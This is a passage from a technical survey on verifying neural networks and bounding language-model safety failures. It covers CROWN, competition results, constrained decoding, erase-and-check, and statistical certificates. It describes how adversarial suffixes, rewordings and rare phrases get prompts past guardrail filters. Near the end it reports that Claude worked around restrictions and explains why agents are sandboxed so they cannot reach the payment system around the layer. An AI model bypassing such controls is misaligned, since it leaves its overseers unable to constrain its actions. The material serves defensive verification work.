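Linear bounds avoid this error because they keep each quantity as a formula in the original inputs. Substituting the formulas gives $z = (x_1 + x_2) + (x_1 - x_2) = 2x_1$. The verifier applies the range of $x_1$ only at the end and gets $[-2, 2]$. CROWN, a widely used method, does this through the whole network.

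### ReLU units and branch and bound

Between its linear steps, a network applies a nonlinear function to each number. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. If a unit's input $y$ can have either sign, no single linear formula describes its output exactly. CROWN instead puts the output between two straight lines. For $y$ between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$,

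$$\lambda y \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(y) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u-l}\,(y - l)$$

where $\lambda$ can be any number from 0 to 1. This replacement is called a relaxation. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts $\lambda$ separately for each unit to get the tightest final bound.

To see what the relaxation costs, suppose the network's output is $\text{ReLU}(y_1) + \text{ReLU}(y_2)$, with $y_1$ and $y_2$ as above, and we want to prove that it never exceeds 2.5. Intervals give an upper bound of 4. The upper line for each unit is $(y + 2)/2$, so linear bounds give

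$$\frac{y_1 + 2}{2} + \frac{y_2 + 2}{2} = x_1 + 2 \le 3$$

This is better, but it still doesn't prove the property. Branch and bound splits the problem into cases and bounds each one:

- If $y_1 < 0$, the first unit outputs zero and the second at most 2, so this case is finished.
- If $y_1 \ge 0$, the first unit outputs exactly $y_1$. The bound is still 3, so the verifier splits this case on the sign of $y_2$.
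- If both are at least zero, the output is $y_1 + y_2 = 2x_1$, which is at most 2.
- If $y_1 \ge 0$ and $y_2 < 0$, the output is $y_1$, which is also at most 2.

The output therefore never exceeds 2, and the property holds. The method is complete for ReLU networks, because after enough splits every unit is linear. But $n$ uncertain units can produce up to $2^n$ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 units, and $2^{300}$ is about $10^{90}$.

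No known algorithm avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Vorobyov and Ilyushin report that the paper on Reluplex, an early verifier, proved the problem NP-complete for ReLU networks. This means a fast algorithm for it would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. One of these is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$".

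A ReLU network can encode such a list, with true as 1 and false as 0. The unit $\text{ReLU}(1 - a - b - (1 - c))$ outputs 1 if the condition above fails and 0 if it holds. Inputs can also be fractions, but a second output can detect them, because $x - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$ is 0 when $x$ is 0 or 1 and positive for every $x$ strictly between them. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether such a network reaches a given output would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

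### Why attention is harder

Language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens. In an attention layer, each token's new vector is a weighted average of vectors from the tokens it can attend to. The softmax function computes the weights from scores $s_1, \ldots, s_K$:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + \cdots + e^{s_K}}$$

A ReLU unit's output depends on one number, but each softmax attention weight depends on every token's score, because all the scores appear in its denominator. Raising one token's score lowers the weights of all the others, and a verifier that bounds each weight separately does not account for this dependence.

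Suppose three tokens contribute the values −1, 1 and 2, and each $e^{s_j}$ lies between 1 and 2. Taken separately, each weight lies between 1/5 and 1/2. The lowest average these ranges allow is

$$-1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + 1 \cdot \tfrac{1}{5} + 2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{5} = 0.1$$

But those weights add up to 0.9, and softmax weights always add up to 1. The true minimum is 0.25, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

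*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) shows how to find the true minimum quickly. If all scores but one are fixed, the average either only rises or only falls as the remaining score increases, so the minimum is at one end of that score's range. Repeating this for each score gives a minimum where every score is at its highest or lowest value. For $K$ tokens, that leaves $2^K$ combinations, but only $K + 1$ need checking. In these, with the tokens ordered from lowest value to highest, those before some cutoff get their highest scores and the rest get their lowest. In the example, the four candidates are 2/3, 1/4, 2/5 and 2/3. For 16 tokens, there are 17 candidates instead of 65,536.

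The researchers added this calculation to a CROWN-style verifier and tested it on small handwritten-digit classifiers with one attention layer. The table gives the share of correctly classified images for which each verifier proved robustness.

| Task | Limit on pixel change | CROWN | With Vertex-Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 73.8% | 91.6% |
| Two digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 20.3% | 77.8% |
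| Two digits, 16 tokens | 0.05 | 0.2% | 26.0% |
| Two digits, 49 tokens | 0.03 | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| Ten digits, 16 tokens | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The two-digit results are a large improvement, but telling 0 from 1 is one of the easiest image recognition tasks. With ten digits, a proof has to rule out nine wrong labels, and the rates are very low. A better softmax bound of the same kind won't raise them, because Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove that no bound computed only from a separate range for each score can beat theirs. The remaining failures must come from other approximations in the calculation, such as ignoring how the scores vary together, or from images on which the classifier can actually be fooled.

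The scores themselves are also hard to bound, because each is a sum of products of two uncertain numbers. If $x$ and $y$ both lie in $[-1, 1]$, then $x - y + 1$ and $y - x + 1$ are both valid upper bounds on $xy$. At $x = 1$, $y = -1$, where the product is −1, the first bound gives 3 and the second gives exactly −1. At $x = -1$, $y = 1$, these values are swapped. An earlier verifier used the same bound for every product. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) blends the two and optimises the mixture for each product.

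The new method was tested on classifiers that judge whether a review is positive, to measure how far one word's vector could move before the proof failed. It did about as well as the old method on classifiers with one layer, but with six layers it proved robustness for changes up to 3.6 times as large.

### VNN-COMP 2026

An annual competition gives the best overall picture of what verifiers can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 questions in the main track, each with a time limit. A tool scores 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The field has grown since the previous year, when *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked only seven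 tools.

| Place | Tool | Questions solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 3,164 (93.8%) | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 3,108 (92.1%) | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 2,679 (79.4%) | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 2,637 (78.2%) | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,991 (59.0%) | 0 |

α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a GPU, has won every year since 2021. Vibecheck is a newcomer that its developers created with Claude Code in two months.

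A tool solves a question either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample that shows it is false. Of α,β-CROWN's 3,164 answers, 1,182 were counterexamples. On a set of 45 questions about traffic-sign classifiers, it found 36 counterexamples, and no tool proved any property. The ACAS Xu results are more encouraging. Three tools settled all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question, although some of these questions originally took days or didn't finish.

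The largest network in the main track was VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties in the VGG16 set. Each property concerns variations on one photograph. Some allow only a single pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues don't state how large the changes may be. The result shows that a verifier can handle a network of this size, but it covers at most 18 photographs.

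The competition's vision transformers are far smaller, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. They classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 robustness properties, with each colour value allowed to change by 1/255, the smallest step in a standard image file. The set excludes images that a simple verifier could already handle and images for which a standard attack finds a counterexample, so the rate doesn't carry over to ordinary images.

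Another tool, ACT, reported proving all 200. This is weak evidence, because the 200 exclude the images on which the attack succeeded, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other questions. On two larger image classifiers, it proved only 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN.

This is a general problem with the competition because nobody knows the right answer to most of the questions. The organisers accept a reported proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, mostly samples the network and reports a property as proved if the samples suggest no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, but they were all correct on one set of 60 questions.

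The organisers have added questions with known answers, including 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems. In the longer term, they want every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Users would then not have to trust a verifier like Vibecheck itself, so it would matter much less that an AI wrote it.

### Rounding errors

Most of these proofs assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, $(10^8 + 1) - 10^8$ gives 0, while $(10^8 - 10^8) + 1$ gives 1. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order from another machine, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware.

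Rounding can also make a verifier unsound. If the true lower bound on a safety margin is slightly below zero and the verifier rounds it to slightly above, it reports a false proof. A verifier can avoid this by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. PyRAT's developers describe their tool as sound in this sense when it runs on a CPU. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi prove their theorems for exact arithmetic but produced the results in the table with ordinary rounding. Even a verifier that rounds safely may prove something about an idealised network instead of the program a company runs.

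VNN-COMP changed its rules in 2026 because of this. It used to accept counterexamples that slightly violated the constraints, so one tool could correctly prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the permitted set. The input must now satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the output with fixed software. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the answer doesn't count against tools that proved the property.

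### Why this doesn't reach frontier language models

Size is the most obvious obstacle. A language model with 100 billion parameters, which is modest by current standards, is over 700 times as large as VGG16 and over a million times as large as the competition's vision transformers. Memory is one limit, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried to ease it by splitting the work across two GPUs. In one design, each GPU stores half the weights and assembles a layer's full weights only when needed. This reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% for wide networks without changing the bounds.

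However, the saving disappeared once branch and bound began. For a digit classifier with 1.5 megabytes of weights, the adjustable slopes for the ReLU units needed about 1.5 gigabytes of memory, because the verifier stores separate slopes for each case it is working on. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to spread the slopes over several GPUs as well.

More memory wouldn't stop bounds from getting looser with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin's second design halves peak memory but has to use plain intervals inside parts of the network. With two layers, its lower bounds differed from those of ordinary CROWN by less than one ten-millionth. The largest difference was 5.64 with four layers and 792 with six. The bounds were still sound, but a bound that is off by 792 can't prove much about a digit classifier. Better relaxations slow this loosening but don't stop it. Large language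 models have dozens of layers and run them all for each new token, so proving something about one paragraph of output would require carrying bounds through hundreds of runs.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One set of competition questions uses some of the best classifiers trained this way. One of these classifiers labels 83.5% of test images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and α,β-CROWN proved it robust to changes of 2/255 for 66.0%. For a network with the same design trained for changes of 8/255, the corresponding figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Few companies would accept a comparable loss of accuracy in a language model.

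The third obstacle is choosing what to prove, which faster computers and tighter bounds don't make easier. An aircraft controller's input set is a range of speeds and distances, but for a language model the obvious choice is every prompt up to some length. Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues (2026), in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, point out that a verifier that can only query the model would have to try all of these prompts in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of ten tokens.

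Researchers often use a region around a word's or sentence's vector instead. The competition includes 1,080 questions of this kind about small networks that classify sentences, for instance by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. Each region is a box around the vectors of several rewordings of one sentence. α,β-CROWN answered all of them, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples. But most points in such regions don't correspond to any text, so a counterexample may be a point that no sentence produces, and a proof doesn't cover a synonym or rewording whose vector falls outside the region.

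The output condition is harder still, because a language model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and nobody can write "doesn't help anyone make a weapon" as a formula over those probabilities. Researchers can verify a small classifier that screens messages, or estimate statistically how often a model fails, but both methods give narrower guarantees.

### Replacing the network with something simpler

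Since the full network is so hard to analyse, some researchers try to prove things about a simpler description of it. Agarwal and colleagues use weighted automata, which have a fixed number of states and a numerical weight on each move between them. To find the weight of a text, one multiplies the weights along each path that reads it and adds up the results. Algorithms already exist for comparing these automata and checking their properties.

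Agarwal and colleagues do the conversion in two steps. They first show that a network reading one token at a time can compute the output of a single attention layer by keeping two running totals, one for the numerator of the softmax average and one for the denominator. They then build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every possible ending, where each entry is the network's output for the combined text. A standard matrix factorisation turns this table into an automaton.

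Both steps become impractical at the scale of a real language model. The running totals depend on the last token of the text, so a network reading from the start would need separate totals for each token that might come last. The table grows even faster. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it needs 2.5 billion rows to cover beginnings of up to two tokens, and as many columns for the endings.

The link back to the original model is also statistical. Agarwal and colleagues use samples to test, at a chosen confidence level, whether the model's distribution over texts is within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the automaton's. Even if it is, and the automaton never produces a forbidden text, the model could still produce one with probability up to $\varepsilon/2$. That risk might be acceptable for spelling mistakes but not for a catastrophic action.

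Understanding how a network works can also make a proof much shorter. Bollig gives a network with three ReLU units that computes

$$\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) - \text{ReLU}(-x_2)$$

The last two terms always add up to $x_2$, and the first adds $x_1 - x_2$ whenever $x_1$ is larger. The output is therefore the larger of the two inputs for every pair of real numbers, and the proof needs no branching. Bollig's second network has the same layout but irregular weights. It outputs 3.049 for the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 for 4 and 9. It also seems to compute roughly the maximum, but there is no similarly simple argument that it does.

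In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues looked for arguments of the first kind in trained transformers. They trained 151 very small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers, worked out how the models did it, and wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies that guarantee a minimum accuracy. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave tighter guarantees. The main difficulty was small errors with no pattern that anyone could explain. A short proof has to allow for the worst case of each one, and these worst cases add up across the network.

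## Bounds on learned filters and on model outputs

Moon and Varshney sort safety guarantees into three levels. The weakest cover only tested inputs, the next cover a stated distribution of inputs, and the strongest cover every action the model could take. Nobody has a guarantee at the strongest level for requirements about the meaning of text, such as "the agent never sends a customer abuse". Several narrower guarantees are available, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest.

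| Method | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained decoding | Every prompt, model and random choice | What the output means |
| Erase-and-check | Every short addition to a prompt that a filter catches | Prompts that the filter misses |
| Region proofs | Every point in a chosen region inside a classifier | Prompts that land outside the region |
| Output bounds | All responses to one prompt | Other prompts |
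| Statistical certificates | The average failure rate on a distribution of prompts | Any particular prompt, and other distributions |

### Constrained decoding

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and ordinary software picks one at random according to those probabilities. In constrained decoding, the software first masks some tokens by setting their probabilities to zero, then scales up the other probabilities so that they add up to 1.

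The mask comes from a formal language $L$, a set of permitted strings that a grammar defines. After the text $s$, the software allows token $t$ only if the result could still grow into a permitted string:

$$\text{allowed}(s) = \{\,t : s \cdot t \text{ is a prefix of some string in } L\,\}$$

It allows the model to stop only when $s$ itself is in $L$. A short induction proves that every finished output is in $L$, whatever the prompt or the model. The empty text is a prefix of some permitted string, each allowed token keeps the text a prefix of one, and generation can end only on a complete permitted string. If a length limit cuts the output short, the result may be only a prefix of a permitted string, and the software has to reject it.

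Suppose $L$ contains only refund requests with an order number and a whole-dollar amount from $1 to $500. The agent then can't write a request for $600, but $L$ still includes a request for a $300 refund on a kettle that was never broken. If requests also have a free-text field for a message to the customer, that message can contain any insult.

A mask can also make the output worse. Suppose the model gives 90% probability to a token that starts a refusal and 10% to the bracket that opens a refund request. If every string in $L$ starts with that bracket, the mask raises the bracket's probability to 100%. The grammar therefore needs to include a way to refuse.

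The guarantee also depends on who runs the model. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that once a model's weights are public, an attacker can remove outside protections like this one.

### Erase-and-check

A guardrail classifier is a learned filter that labels text as harmful or safe. Attackers can often fool one by adding a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful prompt. In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) put a wrapper around the filter that defeats such additions, and their proof does not require analyzing the network.

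The wrapper, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the whole prompt and on each version made by removing the last 1 to $d$ tokens. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any of these. If an attacker adds at most $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful prompt $P$, one of the texts checked is exactly $P$, so the wrapper catches the attack if the filter flags $P$ alone.

With Llama 2 as the filter, the wrapper certifiably detected 92% of 520 harmful prompts. With a small classifier trained for the task, it detected all 120 harmful prompts in the test set. These rates hold against every suffix of up to $d$ tokens. Without the wrapper, an automated attack reduced the small classifier's detection rate to zero by adding only 12 tokens.

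The number of times the filter must run depends on where the attacker may add tokens. Protecting against suffixes of up to 20 tokens takes 21 runs. If the attacker can scatter tokens anywhere, the wrapper has to try erasing every combination of tokens up to the maximum number added. For a 20-token input with up to six added tokens, that takes 60,460 runs. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, protection against six scattered tokens increased the average time per prompt from 0.01 to 28 seconds, even with the small classifier.

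Each extra run of the filter can also flag a harmless prompt by mistake. For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the Llama 2 version labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly, but its accuracy dropped faster when the wrapper also had to erase blocks from the middle. To save compute, one variant runs the filter on a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It caught over 90% of attacks in tests but has no certificate.

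The proof doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request instead of adding to it, because erasing tokens won't recover a prompt that the filter detects.

### Verifying a region inside a classifier

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, try to prove something about the classifier itself. Its transformer turns a prompt into a list of numbers $x$, and a final layer turns that list into a score:

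$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The classifier flags the prompt if the score is above a threshold $\tau$. Kezins and colleagues collect the vectors $x$ for many known harmful prompts and draw a box around them, so that each coordinate $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. They then ask whether the classifier flags every point in the box.

This takes only one calculation. Since $\sigma$ always increases, the lowest score comes from the lowest value of $w \cdot x + b$. The interval method described earlier is exact for a single linear layer, so it finds this value, which lies at one corner of the box:

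$$z_{\min} = b + \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\ w_i u_i)$$

If $\sigma(z_{\min}) > \tau$, the classifier flags the whole box. Otherwise, that corner is a hole.

For example, let $w = (2, -1)$, $b = 0$ and $\tau = 0.5$. If $x_1$ lies in $[1, 3]$ and $x_2$ in $[0, 1.5]$, then $z_{\min} = 2 - 1.5 = 0.5$, so the lowest score is 0.62 and the proof succeeds. If $x_2$ can be as high as 3, then $z_{\min} = -1$ and the lowest score is 0.27, so the box contains an input that scores below $\tau$.

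Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and built regions from 10,000 toxic exchanges. They tried a single box around all the vectors and separate boxes around clusters, rotating each to fit its data tightly. They found a hole in each classifier with every configuration.

An ordinary test on the same data would have revealed these failures without a proof. The lowest scores among the 10,000 exchanges were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below their thresholds of 0.48, 0.37 and 0.80. A box around all the vectors includes those exchanges. The corner may also match no real prompt, and nobody can translate it back into text to check.

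Even a successful proof would cover only the prompts whose vectors fall inside the box. Single boxes built from 9,900 of the exchanges were tested on 100 new harmful ones. GPT-2's box contained 83% of the new vectors, but Llama's contained only 23%. Using separate boxes raised Llama's figure to 28% at best. The proof offers no protection against kinds of harm missing from the original examples. An attacker can also look for a wording whose vector falls outside the box, because the proof covers the last layer but not the transformer that produces the vector.

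The team also replaced the boxes with bell curves fitted to the harmful vectors and calculated how much of each curve lay above the threshold: 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These percentages describe the fitted curves, which may not match real prompts well. At the same thresholds, BERT caught 86 of 100 harmful test prompts and Llama caught all 100. The team chose the thresholds on those test prompts, which inflates the catch rates, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the catch rates and the curve percentages.

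Lowering BERT's threshold to 0.13 raised its figure from 55% to 100%. According to the paper's accuracy figures, the lower threshold also made BERT flag 59 out of 100 harmless test prompts, up from 6.

### Bounds on the responses to one prompt

Another approach is to calculate how likely the model is to write something harmful. Even for a single prompt, this is a probability, because the software picks each token at random. There are too many possible responses to check every one.

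Wadhwa and colleagues explore the responses as a tree in which each branch adds one token. One run of the model gives the probabilities of all the branches from a given point, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability $\mu(s)$ of the text $s$. A fixed check then passes or fails each complete response. If $P$ is the probability that a random response passes, then at any stage of the search

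$$\sum_{s\ \text{passed}} \mu(s) \;\le\; P \;\le\; 1 - \sum_{s\ \text{failed}} \mu(s)$$

The unexplored responses could pass or fail, so the lower bound counts them all as failures and the upper bound counts them all as passes. Unlike a sampling estimate, these bounds cannot be wrong by chance.

In the worked example, a toy model answers a request to list files. Its first token is `ls` with probability 0.60, `echo` with 0.15, `rm` with 0.12, `chmod` with 0.05 or `cat` with 0.05, and with probability 0.03 it writes nothing. The check forbids `rm`, `chmod` and any mention of the password file. A response that contains any of these stays unacceptable whatever the model adds. The constraint is therefore prefix-closed, meaning that every beginning of an acceptable response is also acceptable. This lets the search abandon the `rm` and `chmod` branches immediately, so after one run of the model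 the upper bound on $P$, the probability of an acceptable response, is $1 - 0.12 - 0.05 = 0.83$. Four more runs find three acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.58, so $P$ is between 0.58 and 0.83.

The current version of BEAVER accepts any deterministic check of a complete response and uses prefix closure only to stop early. At each step, it expands the most probable unfinished text. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order can resolve every text above a chosen probability in fewer runs.

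The tests covered five open-weight models and used 300 prompts per task, each combining a request with a system prompt designed to elicit a bad response. A prompt counts as "risky" if the bounds prove that more than 10% of responses fail the check, and "safe" if they prove that at most 10% do.

| Model | Toxic text: risky / safe / undecided | Insecure code: risky / safe / undecided |
|---|---|---|
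| Qwen3-4B | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Qwen3-30B | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

Each prompt took about two minutes. On toxic text, the search proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method with the same budget. That method is a weak baseline, though, because it adds up only the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it draws. The budget of 2,500 runs is enough for at least 78 responses of 32 tokens, and an ordinary confidence interval from those would probably settle many of the same prompts, with a small chance of error.

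The method is much better at proving that a prompt is dangerous than at proving that failures are rare. A prompt labeled "safe" may still produce a failure one time in ten. For Qwen3-30B on toxic text, on average 22% of the probability remained unresolved, so the bounds couldn't have established a failure rate as low as one in a thousand. The results also cover only responses of at most 32 tokens, about two sentences, and rely on a learned classifier to judge toxicity.

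For rarer harms, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) steers a similar search towards branches that resemble harmful responses in the model's internal representation. The steering is heuristic, but the resulting lower bound on the probability of harm is still sound because it adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful responses found. Since the search can miss harmful responses, the bound can show that a prompt is dangerous but not that it is safe.

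Probabilistic model checking calculates the probability that a random system ever reaches a given kind of state. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies it to text by treating each partial response as a state. From each state, the tool follows the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold $\alpha$ or their number reaches a limit. It assigns the remaining probability to a dead-end state. A standard model checker can then answer questions such as "What is the probability that the text eventually contains a gendered word?"

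Given the opening words of *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had a 33% chance of closely matching the novel over the next five tokens, and Gemma-2B had a 6% chance. Given "The player won because", Mistral-7B had a 3.65% chance of using male terms within five tokens and a 0.3% chance of using female ones. The first of those two calculations took 255,085 states and over 13 hours.

The results that Gross and colleagues call exact are exact only for the trimmed tree. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and five tokens, as much as $1 - 0.8^5 = 67\%$ of the probability can be in dead ends, or more if the limit on tokens takes effect first. A reported probability of zero therefore doesn't mean that the real model never writes the text in question. For questions with "eventually", adding the dead-end probability to the result would give a sound upper bound, which is how BEAVER treats unexplored text.

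### No failures in 3,000 trials

A company usually wants to know how often its agent fails across all its customers, not on one prompt. For that it can test a random sample. Suppose it draws 3,000 customer messages independently and reviewers find no harmful replies. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

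$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.000998$$

So the upper bound is about 0.1%, or about 1,000 harmful replies per million messages. The true rate could be far lower, or even zero. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

This is the zero-failure case of the 1934 Clopper–Pearson method. *From Deferral to Learning* (2025) gives the general formula $1 - \delta^{1/n}$ for $n$ trials and confidence $1 - \delta$. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that if many companies ran such tests, at least 95% of their bounds would be above the true rates. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version, which also gives a lower limit and would put the upper limit for this test at 0.12%.

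The trials have to be independent. Testing 100 rewordings of each of 30 messages may be closer to running 30 trials than 3,000, and no failures in 30 trials gives a bound of 9.5%. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which bounds the share of attacks that a filter misses, states the independence assumption. It also uses separate examples for writing the filter's prompt and for calculating the bound, since a filter will usually do better on examples that shaped it. If reviewers notice only half of the harmful replies, the bound doubles from about 0.1% to about 0.2%.

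Sampling conversations is harder than sampling single messages, because each question should follow from the last. C³LLM, a method for certifying conversations, starts from a graph that links harmful questions with similar meanings. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) explains that a random path through the graph becomes a conversation, and that testing many paths gives a bound on how often the model produces something harmful at any point in a conversation. Moon and Varshney note that this testing reveals failures that single-question benchmarks miss.

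Lumos is a programming language for describing distributions of this kind. A short program defines a graph of scenarios and how to turn random parts of the graph into prompts, and the language ensures that the samples are independent. Chaudhary and colleagues used it to test Qwen-VL, a model that reads images, as a driving assistant. They found with high confidence that at least 90% of its responses were incorrect or unsafe when the car was turning right in the rain. They also combined Lumos with BEAVER, using Lumos to sample prompts at random and BEAVER to compute exact bounds for the responses to each one. They found with 95% confidence that Qwen3-4B had at least a 24% chance of revealing private email information under adversarial prompts.

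### When an attacker chooses the inputs

Suppose a filter misses every message that contains one odd phrase, and the phrase appears in one ordinary message in 100,000. A random sample of 3,000 ordinary messages has a 97% chance of not containing it. The 0.1% bound is correct, since the true failure rate on ordinary messages is 0.001%. But an attacker who discovers the phrase can get every message past the filter by including it.

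An attacker can also keep trying. If an agent fails at random on 0.1% of attempts, an attacker who makes 3,000 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success.

Distributions can change without any attacker. Suppose the company expands into a new country and 2% of its messages are now in a language that the test didn't include. The old bound still applies to the other 98%, but the agent could fail on every new message. The overall bound is then

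$$0.98 \times 0.1\% + 0.02 \times 100\% \approx 2.1\%$$

or about 21,000 failures in a million messages. A new version of the model invalidates the old bound completely, because the trials tested a different system.

Testing on hostile prompts helps only partly. Wadhwa and colleagues drew their prompts from a collection of jailbreaks, which are designed to get around a model's safety training. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts for extracting email addresses were risky for each of the five models. This is strong evidence that the models are vulnerable, but a low figure would be much weaker evidence of safety, because the bound applies to a jailbreak picked at random and a real attacker will reuse whichever one works.

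Erase-and-check can make a statistical bound hold against a limited attacker. The small classifier in Kumar and colleagues' test caught all 120 harmful prompts. If those prompts were drawn independently from some distribution, the 95% upper bound on the classifier's miss rate for that distribution is 2.5%. Erase-and-check catches every prompt that the classifier catches, even after an attacker adds a suffix of up to $d$ tokens, so the bound still holds. It no longer holds if the attacker can also choose the harmful prompt, because they can start from one that the classifier misses.

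## The assumptions between a proved layer and a safe system

Suppose a retailer has a proof that its constraint layer lets through only the refunds that its policy permits. The retailer cares about how much money leaves its bank account, but the proof is about a mathematical model of the layer. Drawing a conclusion about the money requires several more assumptions, most of which the retailer has to check by means other than proof.

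### The argument in full

Let $X$ be the outcome that the retailer wants to exclude: the agent makes a refund that takes the total paid on an order above $500. To conclude from the theorem that $X$ never happens, the retailer needs these premises:

1. Every refund that the agent can cause passes through the layer.
2. Modelled actions match real effects, so a request that the model treats as a $300 refund on one order really asks for that.
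3. The facts that the policy reads, such as the total already refunded, are true and current.
4. The policy excludes $X$ whenever those facts are right.
5. The running code is the code that the theorem describes.
6. The tools meet their contracts. The refund tool pays the requested amount, once, to the right customer.
7. The platform and the verifier are sound.

The premises together rule out a refund that takes an order to $600. Suppose the agent made one. The refund passed through the layer (premise 1), and the layer behaved as the theorem describes (premises 5 and 7), so the policy permitted the refund on the facts it read. Those facts were right (premise 3), and the money that left the account matched the request (premises 2 and 6). The policy therefore permitted a refund that took the order to $600, which contradicts premise 4.

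If $p_i$ is the probability that premise $i$ is false, then

$$P(\text{all seven hold}) \;\ge\; 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{7} p_i$$

If each premise has a 2% chance of being false, the retailer can count on only an 86% chance that $X$ won't happen, however certain the theorem is. Nobody can measure these probabilities well, but adding them up helps in deciding what to work on. Proving more about the code achieves little if there is a 10% chance that the agent can reach the payment system another way. If a premise is false, $X$ may still not happen, but the proof no longer rules it out.

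Moon and Varshney list three ways a deployed layer like theirs can fail: the refinement proof doesn't go through, an effect bypasses the modelled interface, or the policy doesn't capture what people intended. Dafny reports a failed proof automatically, but people have to look for the other two.

### Complete mediation in practice

Mediation fails when the agent can produce the same effect without going through the layer. Its process might hold the password to the payment system, or a developer might add a tool that calls that system directly. The layer's log then shows no violation, because it contains only what passed through the layer. The unauthorized refund does appear in the payment company's records, with no matching approval. A daily job can match every refund the agent made to exactly one approval and raise an alarm for any left unmatched.

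That finds the gap only after the money has gone. To close it beforehand, the retailer can isolate the agent, so that only the layer holds the payment password and the network blocks the agent's connections to anything except the layer. The retailer can test this by switching the layer off and running a script in the agent's environment that tries to reach each service, and every attempt should fail.

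Designers also have to notice which actions count as effects. A web search sends its search terms outside the company, even though it looks like reading, so a layer that protects secrets has to check those terms too.

Nobody should rely on the agent to keep to the intended route, because Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions.

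Isolation also rests on assumptions. Moon and Varshney point out that engineers audit sandboxes and operating-system kernels but don't usually prove them correct. They cite Copy Fail, a Linux flaw that let a program raise its own privileges and went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They recommend using a verified layer and a sandbox together, so the sandbox limits the damage if something gets past the verified layer.

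### Actions, facts and tools

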